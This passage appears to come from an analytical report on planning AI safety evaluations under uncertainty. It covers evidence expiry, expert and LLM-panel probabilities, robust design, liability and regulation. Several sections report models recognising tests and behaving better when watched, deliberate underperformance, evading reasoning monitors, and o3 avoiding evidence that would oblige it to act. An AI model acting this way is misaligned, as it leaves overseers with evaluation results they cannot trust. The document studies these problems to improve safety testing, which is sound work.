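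Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, not from operational trials, so their review identifies where test results might not carry over to real use, but not how often this happens.

### How long does a result stay valid?

Under Xu's planning rules, a test result remains valid until a fix invalidates it. Richard and colleagues show how an agent's results can go out of date without any fix. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of activity at sea that is passed from one watch to the next. The picture includes both the agent's observations and its earlier guesses, and the incoming officer can't tell which are which. The guesses affect what the agent does next, although they didn't exist when testers approved it. Because the software version hasn't changed, nothing prompts a new test.

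A planner can allow for this by giving evidence an expiry date. In the example with an 85% prior, one pass raised the probability that the model was safe to 96.2%, and the release threshold was 90.9%. Suppose that an agent built on the model has a 1% chance each week of becoming unsafe through what it accumulates in memory. (This figure is invented, like the others in this section's examples.) After *t* weeks, the probability that it is still safe is

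0.962 × 0.99ᵗ

This falls below the threshold in the sixth week, but would do so in the ninth if the model had passed two evaluations. The developer would then have to test the agent again, clear its memory or withdraw it.

Nobody has a well-founded figure for the weekly 1%. One way to estimate it is to keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, replay some of the live agent's inputs through it, and measure how far the two have diverged. Richard and colleagues propose this and other measures, including rules that reopen approval when behaviour changes by a set amount. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger a new test.

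The problem is smaller for a model without memory, because its weights stay the same until the developer changes them. Evidence about the model may therefore remain useful for longer than evidence about an agent built on it. But new tools or new attacks can make old results less relevant.

### How much rests on the numbers?

In the same example, releasing a safe model is worth $100 million, releasing an unsafe one costs $1,000 million, and the evaluation flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The table shows the evaluation's value, in millions of dollars, for four priors and three levels of sensitivity.

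| Prior probability of safety | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 46.5 | 16.5 | 0 |
| 95% | 30.5 | 20.5 | 10.5 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two zeros in the 80% column arise for opposite reasons. Regardless of the result, the developer would withhold the model at a prior of 60% and release it at 99%. Two advisers with these priors would therefore agree that the evaluation has no value, but disagree about whether to release the model.

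The effect of a drop in sensitivity also depends on the prior. Halving sensitivity removes about two-thirds of the evaluation's value at a prior of 95%, and all of it at 85%, because a pass then no longer brings the model up to the release threshold.

### When the model reacts to the test

Suppose an unsafe model recognises the evaluation half the time and then behaves well enough to pass. The sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. With an 85% prior probability that the model is safe, releasing it if it passes would now bring in an expected 0.85 × 0.9 × 100 = $76.5 million from safe models and lose an expected 0.15 × 0.6 × 1,000 = $90 million from unsafe ones. The developer should withhold the model whatever the result, so the evaluation is worth nothing. It has value only if its sensitivity is above 49%, so an unsafe model must recognise it less than about 39% of the time.

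Recognising a test may make a model behave better or worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, points out that a model may behave badly because it sees that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that it matters what a model thinks is being tested, and links the belief that a test measures capabilities to greater compliance with requests. The paper therefore advises evaluators to report these beliefs separately instead of aiming to reduce one overall rate of test awareness.

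If *r* is the share of tests that unsafe models recognise, the planner needs

sensitivity = (1 − r) × sensitivity when unrecognised + r × sensitivity when recognised

Suppose the sensitivity is 80% when the model doesn't recognise the test, and *r* is 50%. If the model always passes when it recognises the test, overall sensitivity is 40%. If recognition has no effect, overall sensitivity stays at 80%. If the model misbehaves more freely when it thinks it is in a simulation, and the test then catches 95% of unsafe models, overall sensitivity rises to 87.5%. The planner can't determine which of these is right from a measured recognition rate alone.

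Safe models may also misbehave in an obvious simulation, which would raise the false alarm rate. In the example, a rise from 10% to 30% would reduce the evaluation's value from $46.5 million to $29.5 million. Halving the sensitivity would reduce it more, because releasing an unsafe model costs much more than withholding a safe one.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models from seven families in eight experiments. It treats as separate questions whether a model detects a test, whether it changes its safety behaviour as a result, and whether it merely reacts to the test's format. For example, a model might pick out test questions by their multiple-choice layout without drawing any conclusion about how to behave.

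GPT-6 Astra shows how a model's awareness of being tested can undermine a good result. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But the AI news publication Transformer reported that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol's did. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may recognise tests even more often than this reasoning shows. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests, in Transformer's words, "somewhat useless". Astra may be better behaved than Sol, but its scores can't show whether it is or whether it is just better at recognising tests.

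A model may also underperform on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, largely in tests that instructed it to do so. This suggests that a model might be able to hide deliberate underperformance, but it doesn't show how often a model would try to without being told.

Suppose that deliberate underperformance made the evaluation in the example lose three in eight of its correct flags. Its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 50%, and its value with an 85% prior would fall from $46.5 million to $1.5 million.

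A developer could take a model it knows to be unsafe and run it through the same scenarios with and without signs of a test, to measure how the test's sensitivity changes when the model recognises it. The developer could train an unsafe model for this purpose, but one that became unsafe unintentionally might react differently.

### Can experts supply the probabilities?

When data is missing, one option is to ask experts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence to place in them. They applied it to an existing template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability to cause harm.

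They worked through one small part of the argument in detail, the claim that if criminals used the model in a new type of attack, the developer would take it offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and shut the model down within one more. Each of these three claims has its own evidence and an assumption, such as that an emergency drill was realistic. A final assumption, that no time passes between the steps, brings the number of components to seven.

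Assurance 2.0 has two methods for combining the probabilities of the components. The product method multiplies them, which is correct if they are independent. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the chances that each is false and subtracts the total from 1. As an illustration, Barrett and colleagues assigned probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the evidence for the three steps, and assigned probabilities to the assumptions as well. The product method gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

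To reach 95% confidence, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubted that experts could justify probabilities that high, especially for predictions such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. The full safety case has many more components, so each would need an even higher probability.

The result also depends on how the doubts overlap, which expert estimates for each component don't determine. If each of the seven components is 95% likely to hold, the product method gives 70%. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 65%, the lowest possible figure. If a single cause, such as an overworked security team, would make all seven fail together, the figure is 95%. In the example above, a developer with a prior of 65% should skip the evaluation and withhold the model, while one with a prior of 95% is already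 above the release threshold.

Barrett and colleagues also tested a way to produce the estimates, based on the Delphi method, in which experts forecast separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, assigned to 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the forecasts fell below ten percentage points. The final forecast gave more weight to copies whose forecasts changed least between rounds.

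The team first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. By their measure, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning, for example, that events it gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. But calibration alone is a weak test. If 30 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who said 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

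The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight objections to the cyber safety case was valid. It gave 67% to the objection that developers have reasons not to shut their models down, and 19% to the objection that a model might scheme and evade the fine-tuning meant to bring out its abilities. Across ten repeats, the standard deviations were only four to seven percentage points.

These small differences show that the method gives repeatable answers, but the answers could still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, and the weighting rewards consistency more than accuracy. Barrett and colleagues expect that panels mixing people and models would do better.

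Even so, a rough estimate can show a planner how much possible evasion affects the evaluation's value. Suppose the planner treats the 19% as the chance that an unsafe model can always evade the evaluation. The sensitivity then falls from 80% to 65%, and the evaluation's value with an 85% prior falls to about $24 million. If the true chance were 39% or more, the evaluation would be worthless, so the developer can focus on finding out whether the chance is below 39%.

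Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but concluded that trying improves a safety case. They also recommend using the estimates to decide which objections to investigate first, based on how likely each is to be valid, how much it would weaken the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve.

### Planning for a model that may be wrong

Statisticians have a related problem when they choose experiments. They usually pick the experiment with the largest expected information gain, but they calculate that gain from a statistical model that may be wrong. Three recent methods try to protect the choice from errors in the model. Their developers tested them on simulated problems such as drug trials, not on AI evaluations.

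*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats planning as a game against an imaginary opponent. After the experimenter chooses a design, the opponent changes the probabilities, including the prior, so that the experimenter learns as little as possible. The opponent can move only a limited distance from the experimenter's own model, because the game would otherwise be hopeless. The experimenter chooses the design that does best against this opponent.

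The solution also changes how the experimenter should learn from a result. In place of Bayes' rule, the updated probability is

posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the result)^α

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, this is the ordinary rule. The smaller α is, the less each result counts.

In an A/B test, which compares success rates in two groups, the method reduced the error in the estimates from 0.106 to 0.071 when results varied more than the model assumed. In a regression problem where extreme values were more common than expected, it reduced the error only from 0.257 to 0.247. The ordinary method also greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and smaller values of α made the stated uncertainty more realistic. But the experimenter must choose α before seeing any data, and the researchers warn that the worst-case approach can be too cautious.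 They have not yet extended it to plan several experiments in sequence.

The method also has a weakness for release decisions, because it discounts bad results as well as good ones. Suppose a developer is 98% sure that its model is safe, and then the evaluation flags it. The ordinary rule lowers the probability to 86%, below the 90.9% threshold for release, so the developer withholds the model. With α = 0.5, the probability falls only to 94.5%, and the developer releases it. The opponent in this game tries to make the experiment uninformative, but a release planner needs protection against an opponent that makes an unsafe model look safe.

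*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the probability of a result with a loss function, which measures how badly the result fits the model. The experimenter can pick a loss function that gives less weight to outliers and use it both to choose experiments and to learn from them. A "learning rate" controls how much the data count overall.

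In one test, the task was to locate two hidden objects from signal readings. When some readings were corrupted, the new method found both objects but the ordinary method did not. In a drug-dosing problem, the new method did better than the ordinary one when the model was wrong, but worse when the model was right, because it learned more slowly. Experimenters also have to set the learning rate by hand, usually before they have any data.

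This approach treats surprising results as probable mistakes. That makes sense for a faulty sensor, but in a safety evaluation the surprise may be the most important finding. Suppose a model usually scores about 5 on a hacking test, give or take 5, but scores 20 in one run. One of the weighting rules that Barlas and colleagues use would give that run roughly a tenth of its normal influence. The developer should instead read the transcript to find out what happened.

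Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analysed active learning, in which the learner chooses which data to collect. They split the prediction error into three parts:

error = a² + b² + 2ab, averaged over the cases the model will meet in use

Here *a* is how far the best available model is from the truth, and *b* is how far the learner's current estimate is from that best model. Suppose someone fits a straight line to a curve. At some point, the best possible line is 3 units too high and the current line is another 2 units above it, so the squared error is 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. If the current line were instead 2 units below the best one, the two errors would partly cancel, and the squared error would be 9 + 4 − 12 = 1. More data can bring *b* down to zero, which leaves a squared error of 9 in both cases. In the second case, the prediction at that point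 would therefore get worse.

Unrepresentative data can increase the error caused by a wrong model. If long agent sessions make up 20% of real use but only 1% of the tests, the upper limit that Tang and colleagues derive for the error can become 20 times larger. Their method therefore selects data that are informative, resemble the cases expected in use, and make the two errors offset each other. When the model was wrong, it gave the lowest error of the methods they compared in all three of their test problems. But it did so badly in some of Barlas and colleagues' drug-dosing tests that they left it off the chart, so its advantage may depend on the problem.

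To use this method, a developer must know how people will use the model. The developer can estimate ordinary use from the records of earlier models, but has much less evidence about new abilities or new kinds of attack.

### Ranges and revisions

A planner who can't defend a single prior can use a range. Suppose the developer's advisers put the probability that the model is safe between 80% and 90%. The evaluation is worth $32 million at the lower end and $61 million at the upper end. At both ends, the developer should release the model after a pass and withhold it after a flag. If the evaluation costs $15 million, the developer should run it, and the advisers don't need to agree on a prior first.

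If the range is 60% to 90%, the evaluation may be worth nothing. A developer that wants the best worst-case outcome would skip it and save the $15 million. One that wants to limit its largest possible regret would run it, because the $15 million it could waste is less than the $46 million net gain it could miss by skipping the evaluation. The developer can't choose between these rules from the range alone.

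More results can make the disagreement irrelevant. With a prior between 60% and 90%, one pass gives a probability of safety between 87% and 98%, a range that still includes the release threshold. After a second independent pass, the lower end is 97%. But if the sensitivity might be as low as 40%, two passes would raise the lower end only to 77%, so repeating a test that the model may be able to evade is a slow way to find out whether it is safe.

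Replanning after each result has a more basic limit, because updating only moves probability between possibilities the planner has already listed. Bayes' rule multiplies each possibility's prior probability by a number that depends on the result. A fault that is not on the list effectively has a prior probability of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the result.

A planner can still notice that the list or the numbers must be wrong. Suppose the plan gives each of 20 evaluations a 12.6% chance of flagging the model, so the planner expects two or three flags but gets eight. If the results are independent, the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 500. The planner should then stop and rethink the system model instead of just updating it. The surprise may come from a wrong prior, shared errors or a new kind of fault, and people have to investigate which.

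### Faults that nobody has listed

To calculate what an evaluation is worth, a planner needs each fault's probability, the chance that the evaluation would reveal it, and the harm it would cause. The planner has none of these for a fault that nobody has imagined. Expert panels and ranges can supply numbers only for faults that someone has described. Robust design allows for small errors in the planner's model, but leaving out a new kind of fault may be a large error. Adaptive auditing can find unexpected inputs on which an AI model does badly, but someone must first decide what counts as doing badly.

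The planner could add an entry called "something else" to the list and give it a probability. Suppose that probability is 3%, such a fault would do as much harm as the listed ones, and none of the planned evaluations could detect it. After two passes, the probability that the model is free of listed faults is 99.1%, so the overall probability that it is safe is 0.991 × 0.97, or about 96%. If "something else" has a probability of 10%, the overall probability is 89%, and further passes could not raise it above 90%. The model could then never reach the release threshold of 90.9%, so the developer would have to look for faults outside its list or find a way to limit the harm.

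The 3% or 10% is a guess, but past searches can help inform it. In 1953, I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If red-teamers have recorded 40 problems, and six kinds of problem have appeared only once, there is about a 15% chance that the next problem they find will be of a new kind. The estimate doesn't cover faults that the red-teamers' methods would always miss.

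Barrett and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with monitoring after release. The safety case template relies on monitoring because nobody can test in advance for unknown types of attack. But monitoring might also miss a new type of attack, and Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess that remaining risk. The developer can't do this convincingly without knowing what the attack would be.

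A plan can still reserve time for open-ended search. Suppose a developer has ten weeks of expert time for evaluations and leaves two of them free of assigned tasks or targets. During those two weeks, the experts investigate whatever looks strange. If they find a new kind of fault, the developer adds it to the system model, designs an evaluation for it, and plans again. If the search is still turning up serious new faults when the two weeks end, the developer extends it.

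The developer should set this time aside before comparing the other evaluations, because any estimate of the search's value would be little more than a guess. If there is a 5% chance of a serious unlisted fault and the search would have a 30% chance of finding it, the search is worth 0.05 × 0.3 × $1,000 million, or $15 million. If those chances are 1% and 10%, it is worth $1 million. A planner who ranked the search against evaluations with better-supported values could justify cutting it whenever time ran short.

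The searchers should include people who had no part in building the safety case. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers may look for evidence that their own model is safe, and recommend reviews by the team, then by others in the company, and finally by outsiders whose job is to find flaws. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved credited this partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

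Barrett and colleagues also suggest emphasizing resilience more, which reduces the harm from a fault even if nobody foresaw it. If the developer could withdraw the model quickly enough to halve the harm from any unsafe release, the harm cost would fall from $1,000 million to $500 million, and the release threshold would fall from 90.9% to 83.3%. A model with an 89% probability of safety would then be worth releasing, even with the 10% chance of an unlisted fault. But the developer would first need good evidence that it could detect the problem in time and that its executives would withdraw the model.

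## Whose losses should the plan count, and who sets the threshold?

The calculations so far have counted all the harm an unsafe model would do as the developer's loss, but much of that harm would fall on other people. A company that plans for its own profit would count only the part it expects to pay for through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

### The gap between private and social value

In the base example, a model has an 85% chance of being safe, releasing a safe model is worth $100 million, and releasing an unsafe one costs $1,000 million. The evaluation flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose the developer bears only a tenth of the harm cost (all figures in this section's examples are invented). An unsafe release then costs the developer $100 million, so the minimum chance of safety it requires for release is 50% instead of 90.9%. It would release the model untested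 and expect to gain $70 million, while society would expect to lose $65 million.

The evaluation is worth $3.5 million to this developer. After a flag, the developer would withhold the model, which avoids an expected loss of $12 million and gives up $8.5 million. To a planner who counts all the harm, the same evaluation is worth $46.5 million. If it costs $10 million to run, the developer will skip it.

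| Share of the harm the developer bears | Its own release threshold | Its decision without a test | Value of the evaluation to it ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | Release | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | Release | 3.5 |
| 25% | 71% | Release | 21.5 |
| 50% | 83% | Release | 51.5 |
| 100% | 91% | Withhold | 46.5 |

At 5%, the developer would release the model even after a flag. At 50%, it would value the evaluation more than society does, because the prior is so close to the developer's own threshold. So a company's willingness to pay for tests doesn't prove that it counts all the harm.

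Some of the benefits of a safe model also go to other people. If the developer received a tenth of the benefit and bore a tenth of the harm, its threshold would be correct, at 90.9%. But the evaluation would be worth only $4.65 million to the developer, so it would skip the test and withhold a model that is probably safe.

### When liability works

The standard economic remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) worked out when this succeeds, using a model with one developer, two periods, and harm to outsiders proportional to the number of users. Nobody in the model knows how large the harm will be, and the developer expects less of it than the regulator does.

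If the developer and society agreed about the risks, making the developer pay for all the harm that occurred would lead it to test and release as society would want. But an optimistic developer underestimates how much it will have to pay. Suppose the developer in the base example faces full liability but is 98% sure that its model is safe. It expects an untested release to earn 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = $78 million. The evaluation is worth $6.2 million to it, so it would still skip the evaluation at a cost of $10 million.

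To correct for optimism with a tax set in advance, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, so they would pretend to be pessimistic. Liability also fails, even when the developer and regulator agree on the risk, if the developer can't pay for a disaster. A company that could pay at most $250 million would behave like the one in the table that bears 25% of the harm.

### A limited release as a test

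Guerreiro and colleagues instead recommend that the regulator make two decisions. First, it either permits full release or limits the model to a set number of users. If it sets a limit, it later uses what everyone has learned to decide whether to permit wide release or order withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because it controls the number of users directly.

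In their analysis, a limited release to μ users produces useful information with probability (μ/κ)^α. Here κ is the number of users that makes learning certain, and α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the chance rises. The best number of test users is

μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

where N is the population and Λ is the expected future gain per person from a better-informed decision, divided by the expected net harm per test user. With α at ½, κ at 1 million, N at 100 million and Λ at 0.01, the answer is 250,000 users, who give a 50% chance of learning something. A developer that counted less of the harm, and so had a Λ of 0.02, would choose a million users.

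The researchers cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example of a limited release. Anthropic chose that restriction itself, whereas the researchers propose that a regulator set the limit and make the second decision.

The policy proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues depends largely on two assumptions. First, they measure social welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the policy is best for society only if those beliefs are sound. An overcautious regulator would hold back good models under the same rule. Second, they assume that harm falls in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for a chatbot that misleads people, but a single test user with a dangerous enough model could do most of the damage.

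### Should society release in order to learn?

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually, because in their analysis people learn about the risks as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that this conclusion depends on how people learn. If they learn only by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption reveals harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it.

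A small example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a model would be useful for two years. Each year of full use is worth $50 million if the model is safe and costs $500 million if it isn't, and there is an 85% chance that it is safe. Whether it is safe becomes known by the end of the first year, either without any use or only through use. The table gives the average payoff of each plan in millions of dollars.

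| Situation | Wait a year, then decide | Release to everyone, withdraw if unsafe | Release to a tenth, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth comes out anyway | 42.5 | 10 | 39.3 |
| Only use reveals it | 0 | 10 | 39.3 |
| Only use reveals it, and any release of an unsafe model does the full $1,000 million of harm | 0 | −65 | −103.3 |

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for patience fits the first row, and Gans's case for speed fits the second. But even in the second row, a limited release is much better than a full one. Gans takes a similar view in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he accepts that AI's harms may be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

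The third row is the main difficulty for learning by release. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case with no second decision, so the regulator should permit a model only if its expected benefits already exceed its expected harms. But irreversible harm doesn't always rule out a limited release. If releasing an unsafe model to a tenth of users did only $100 million of permanent damage, the limited release plan would still be worth about $32 million. The most important factor is whether the damage stays in proportion to the size of the release, which it may not if someone steals the model's weights or uses the model to make a weapon.

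*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies technology that nobody can un-invent. The developer learns about the technology privately, and the regulator doesn't know what it learns or how fast. The main worry is "weak optimism", in which each month without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to satisfy a regulator with the same information. In the base example, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm has a threshold of 50%, so it could continue indefinitely at 60% or 70% confidence.

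Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that without a hard limit on development, the regulator's worst-case losses can grow without bound. Their solution is to charge a fixed fee, add no further tax on research up to the limit, and stop development there. The regulator can move the limit only in response to new evidence of its own, not the developer's optimism. This protects against the worst case but sometimes stops a technology that would have turned out well.

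### Approval before release, withdrawal after

Testing before release and learning afterwards can also work together. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies a product that is either good or bad for society. Research before release costs money. Learning continues after release at no direct cost, but a bad product does harm until someone withdraws it.

The best plan has three confidence thresholds. The planner drops the project if confidence falls below the lowest and releases the product if confidence reaches the highest. After release, the planner withdraws the product if confidence falls below the middle one. A product can therefore stay on the market at a level of confidence that would have been too low to release it. An unregulated company that earned the same from good and bad products would release at once and never withdraw.

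Which rules work best depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company:

- If the company captures all the benefit, full liability is enough.
- If a little of the benefit goes to others, the regulator should set the ideal approval and withdrawal standards and add some liability. Without liability, the company would test for too long in the hope of eventually winning approval, because it doesn't bear the loss from a bad product.
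- If much of the benefit goes to others, the regulator should drop liability and make its standards more lenient, since the company might otherwise not pay for the research at all.

Henry and colleagues use new drugs as an example of the last case. A frontier developer could argue for the same treatment, because other people would gain much of the benefit of a safe model. But the analysis mainly concerns harm that builds up steadily and stops when the product is withdrawn, which is more like a drug's side effects than a sudden catastrophe. It therefore makes leniency look safer than it would be for the most dangerous models.

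### Testing just enough to pass

A regulator that sets the right threshold can still gain little from it if the developer designs the tests. Suppose a model is 85% likely to be safe before testing, and the regulator approves any model that is at least 90.9% likely to be safe. The developer chooses an evaluation that passes every safe model and flags only 43% of unsafe ones. A pass then raises the probability that the model is safe to 90.9%, just enough for approval, and the model passes 93.5% of the time.

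Society gains nothing from this evaluation, because the average benefit of $85 million from the safe models it passes is offset by an equal average loss from the unsafe ones. The original evaluation passes the model only 79.5% of the time but is worth $46.5 million.

A developer can get the same result by running many small tests and stopping as soon as the probability reaches the threshold. Anytime-valid inference doesn't prevent this, because the developer hasn't misstated any evidence, only stopped at the point that suits it best. Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026) point out in *Designing persuasive experiments* that drug companies with complete freedom over their trials would always stop when the regulator was just indifferent between approving and rejecting.

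They propose that the regulator judge each design before the trial starts and approve it if its expected benefit to society reaches a set minimum, such as the benefit of a conventional trial. In the base example, the regulator could require an evaluation worth at least $46.5 million, which would rule out the weak test above. The regulator wouldn't need to know the developer's costs or motives. In calculations based on past clinical trials, the best designs under this rule needed over 48% fewer patients than conventional trials with the same social benefit, saving nearly $6 million.

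The proposal requires the company and the regulator to share a prior, an assumption that Guerreiro and colleagues doubt holds for AI. The company must also commit to its design and reveal every result. Otherwise, with the losses calculated earlier, it could repeat a test until it passed and report only the pass. Requiring the company to register every test in advance would make this harder.

### Who chooses to be tested?

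A threshold also affects which companies apply for approval. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) assumes that a company knows how good its product is and decides whether to apply and how large a trial to run. A drug no better than existing ones has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so its maker can expect to profit from applying if 5% of the revenue from an approved drug exceeds the cost of the trial.

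The regulator can therefore keep ineffective drugs out by setting the level below cost divided by revenue. For heart drugs, the researchers use a median fixed cost of $141 million and revenue of $3,560 million, which gives 4% before adding the cost per patient. They conclude that the usual 5% level fits typical drug revenues. A stricter level would only discourage makers of effective drugs with low sales.

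This kind of screening would work poorly for AI if evaluations were cheap compared with revenue. In the base example, an unsafe model passes 20% of the time. A developer that knew its model was unsafe and bore none of the harm would pay $10 million for a 20% chance of earning $100 million. To deter it, the regulator would need a test that unsafe models passed less than 10% of the time, or less than 1% if release earned $1 billion.

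High testing costs cause the opposite problem, because a developer may give up on a good product. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes that the developer run trials one at a time, with the option to quit after any of them, while the regulator adds up the evidence with an anytime-valid test. If the developer wins approval, the regulator refunds part of its costs.

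In one simulation, an antibiotic cured 65% of patients, against a required 50%. It would earn its maker $240 million and bring society $2 billion. The maker could run up to four trials of up to 200 patients each. Four full trials would cost about $248 million, more than the drug would earn, so the maker would often quit. The best refund, 10.8% of the costs, raised the benefit to society by about 5.5% and cut the chance of quitting by about 22%.

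Running trials in sequence mattered more than the refund. Compared with a single trial of up to 800 patients, the full scheme increased the social benefit by 50–60%, or by more than 35% if the single trial also had the best refund. But the simulated drug was effective, and the formula for social benefit does not subtract harm from a bad product. The scheme limits that risk only through a 5% cap on wrongful approvals.

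A subsidy could also help in the base example. The developer that bears a tenth of the harm values the $10 million evaluation at $3.5 million, so a payment of just over $6.5 million would persuade it to test. Society would then expect to gain $36.5 million after the cost of the test, instead of losing $65 million. For AI, the payment should not depend on approval, because that would give the developer another reason to want the model to pass.

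### Do AI models look before they deploy?

Developers may also leave some of these choices to AI agents. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) introduced SAFE, a benchmark that tests whether models look at safety evidence when they don't have to. Each model plays a professional, such as a clinical director, who must decide whether to deploy an AI system. It can inspect the evidence first or deploy at once. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing.

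Tafveez varied the probability of a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), its severity, how the evidence was offered, and the points charged for inspection (0, 10, 30 or 60). In a fifth inspection condition, "Extreme", asking for the evidence could trigger a mandatory review and cancellation. With five professional settings, this made 900 scenarios, and Tafveez ran each model on every scenario five times. The main results come from the 300 scenarios that offered a named report directly.

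| Model | Inspected overall | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

The overall inspection rates seem to include the Extreme condition, although Tafveez says it needs separate analysis. The paper also gives rates based on the majority choice in each scenario, and all four match a whole number of scenarios out of 300 (GPT-5.5's 69.0% is 207). None matches a whole number out of the 240 scenarios that remain without the Extreme condition. This matters because three of the models almost always inspected in that condition. If GPT-5.5 and Sonnet always did, they inspected only about 60% and 65% of the time at ordinary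 prices.

Charging for inspection made the models inspect much less often. In a separate experiment with 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and had no further consequences. At a price of 60 points, Opus inspected 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Sonnet 32% and o3 18%.

Tafveez doesn't compare the models with a player who maximises points, but the payoffs allow a rough comparison. If any problem would make the deployment fail, finding it first avoids a loss of 150 points. Inspection is then worth 15, 60 or 105 points when the probability of a problem is 10%, 40% or 70%. A points maximiser would spend 10 points on inspection but not 30 when the probability is 10%, and would inspect at all four prices when it is 70%. Across those prices, its inspection rate would rise from 50% to 100%. The rates of Sonnet, GPT-5.5 and o3 rose by only 13 to 21 percentage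 points, although including the Extreme condition may account for some of the difference.

The models' strong response to severity is easier to defend. A negligible problem shouldn't stop a deployment, so inspecting for one has little value, and the calculation above applies only to serious problems. The models' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. When Tafveez raised the probability to 70% in scenarios where Sonnet had skipped the evidence, the change appeared in over 90% of Sonnet's explanations, but Sonnet's decision changed in only 30% of cases.

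Tafveez also tested whether models avoid evidence that would oblige them to act. When inspection was free but any problem found had to be fixed, which could mean delay or cancellation, o3's inspection rate fell from 100% to 40%. It was 86% when delay and cancellation weren't mentioned. The risk of losing points therefore seemed to reduce o3's inspections more than the duty to fix a problem did. These exercises were short and artificial, and they offered the evidence explicitly. An agent doing real work might not notice that evidence was missing.

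Companies face a similar incentive. If a regulator imposed a delay costing $30 million after every flag, the expected cost in the base example would be about $6 million. The evaluation is worth only $3.5 million to a developer that bears a tenth of the harm, so that developer would refuse the test even if it were free. A regulator that attaches penalties to bad results therefore needs to make the test compulsory.

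### Who sets the threshold in law?

Medicine has a precedent for a legal threshold stated as a probability. According to Adusumilli and Vemulapati, American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine because the probability that it was more than 30% effective exceeded 99.5%.

AI law is less specific. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast the European Union, which bans some high-risk uses and provides for supervised testing before full deployment, with the United States, which has relied more on liability after harm occurs. Among the American bills of late 2026, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to an approval threshold because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two others, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government block dangerous models, but none of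 the three bills is law.

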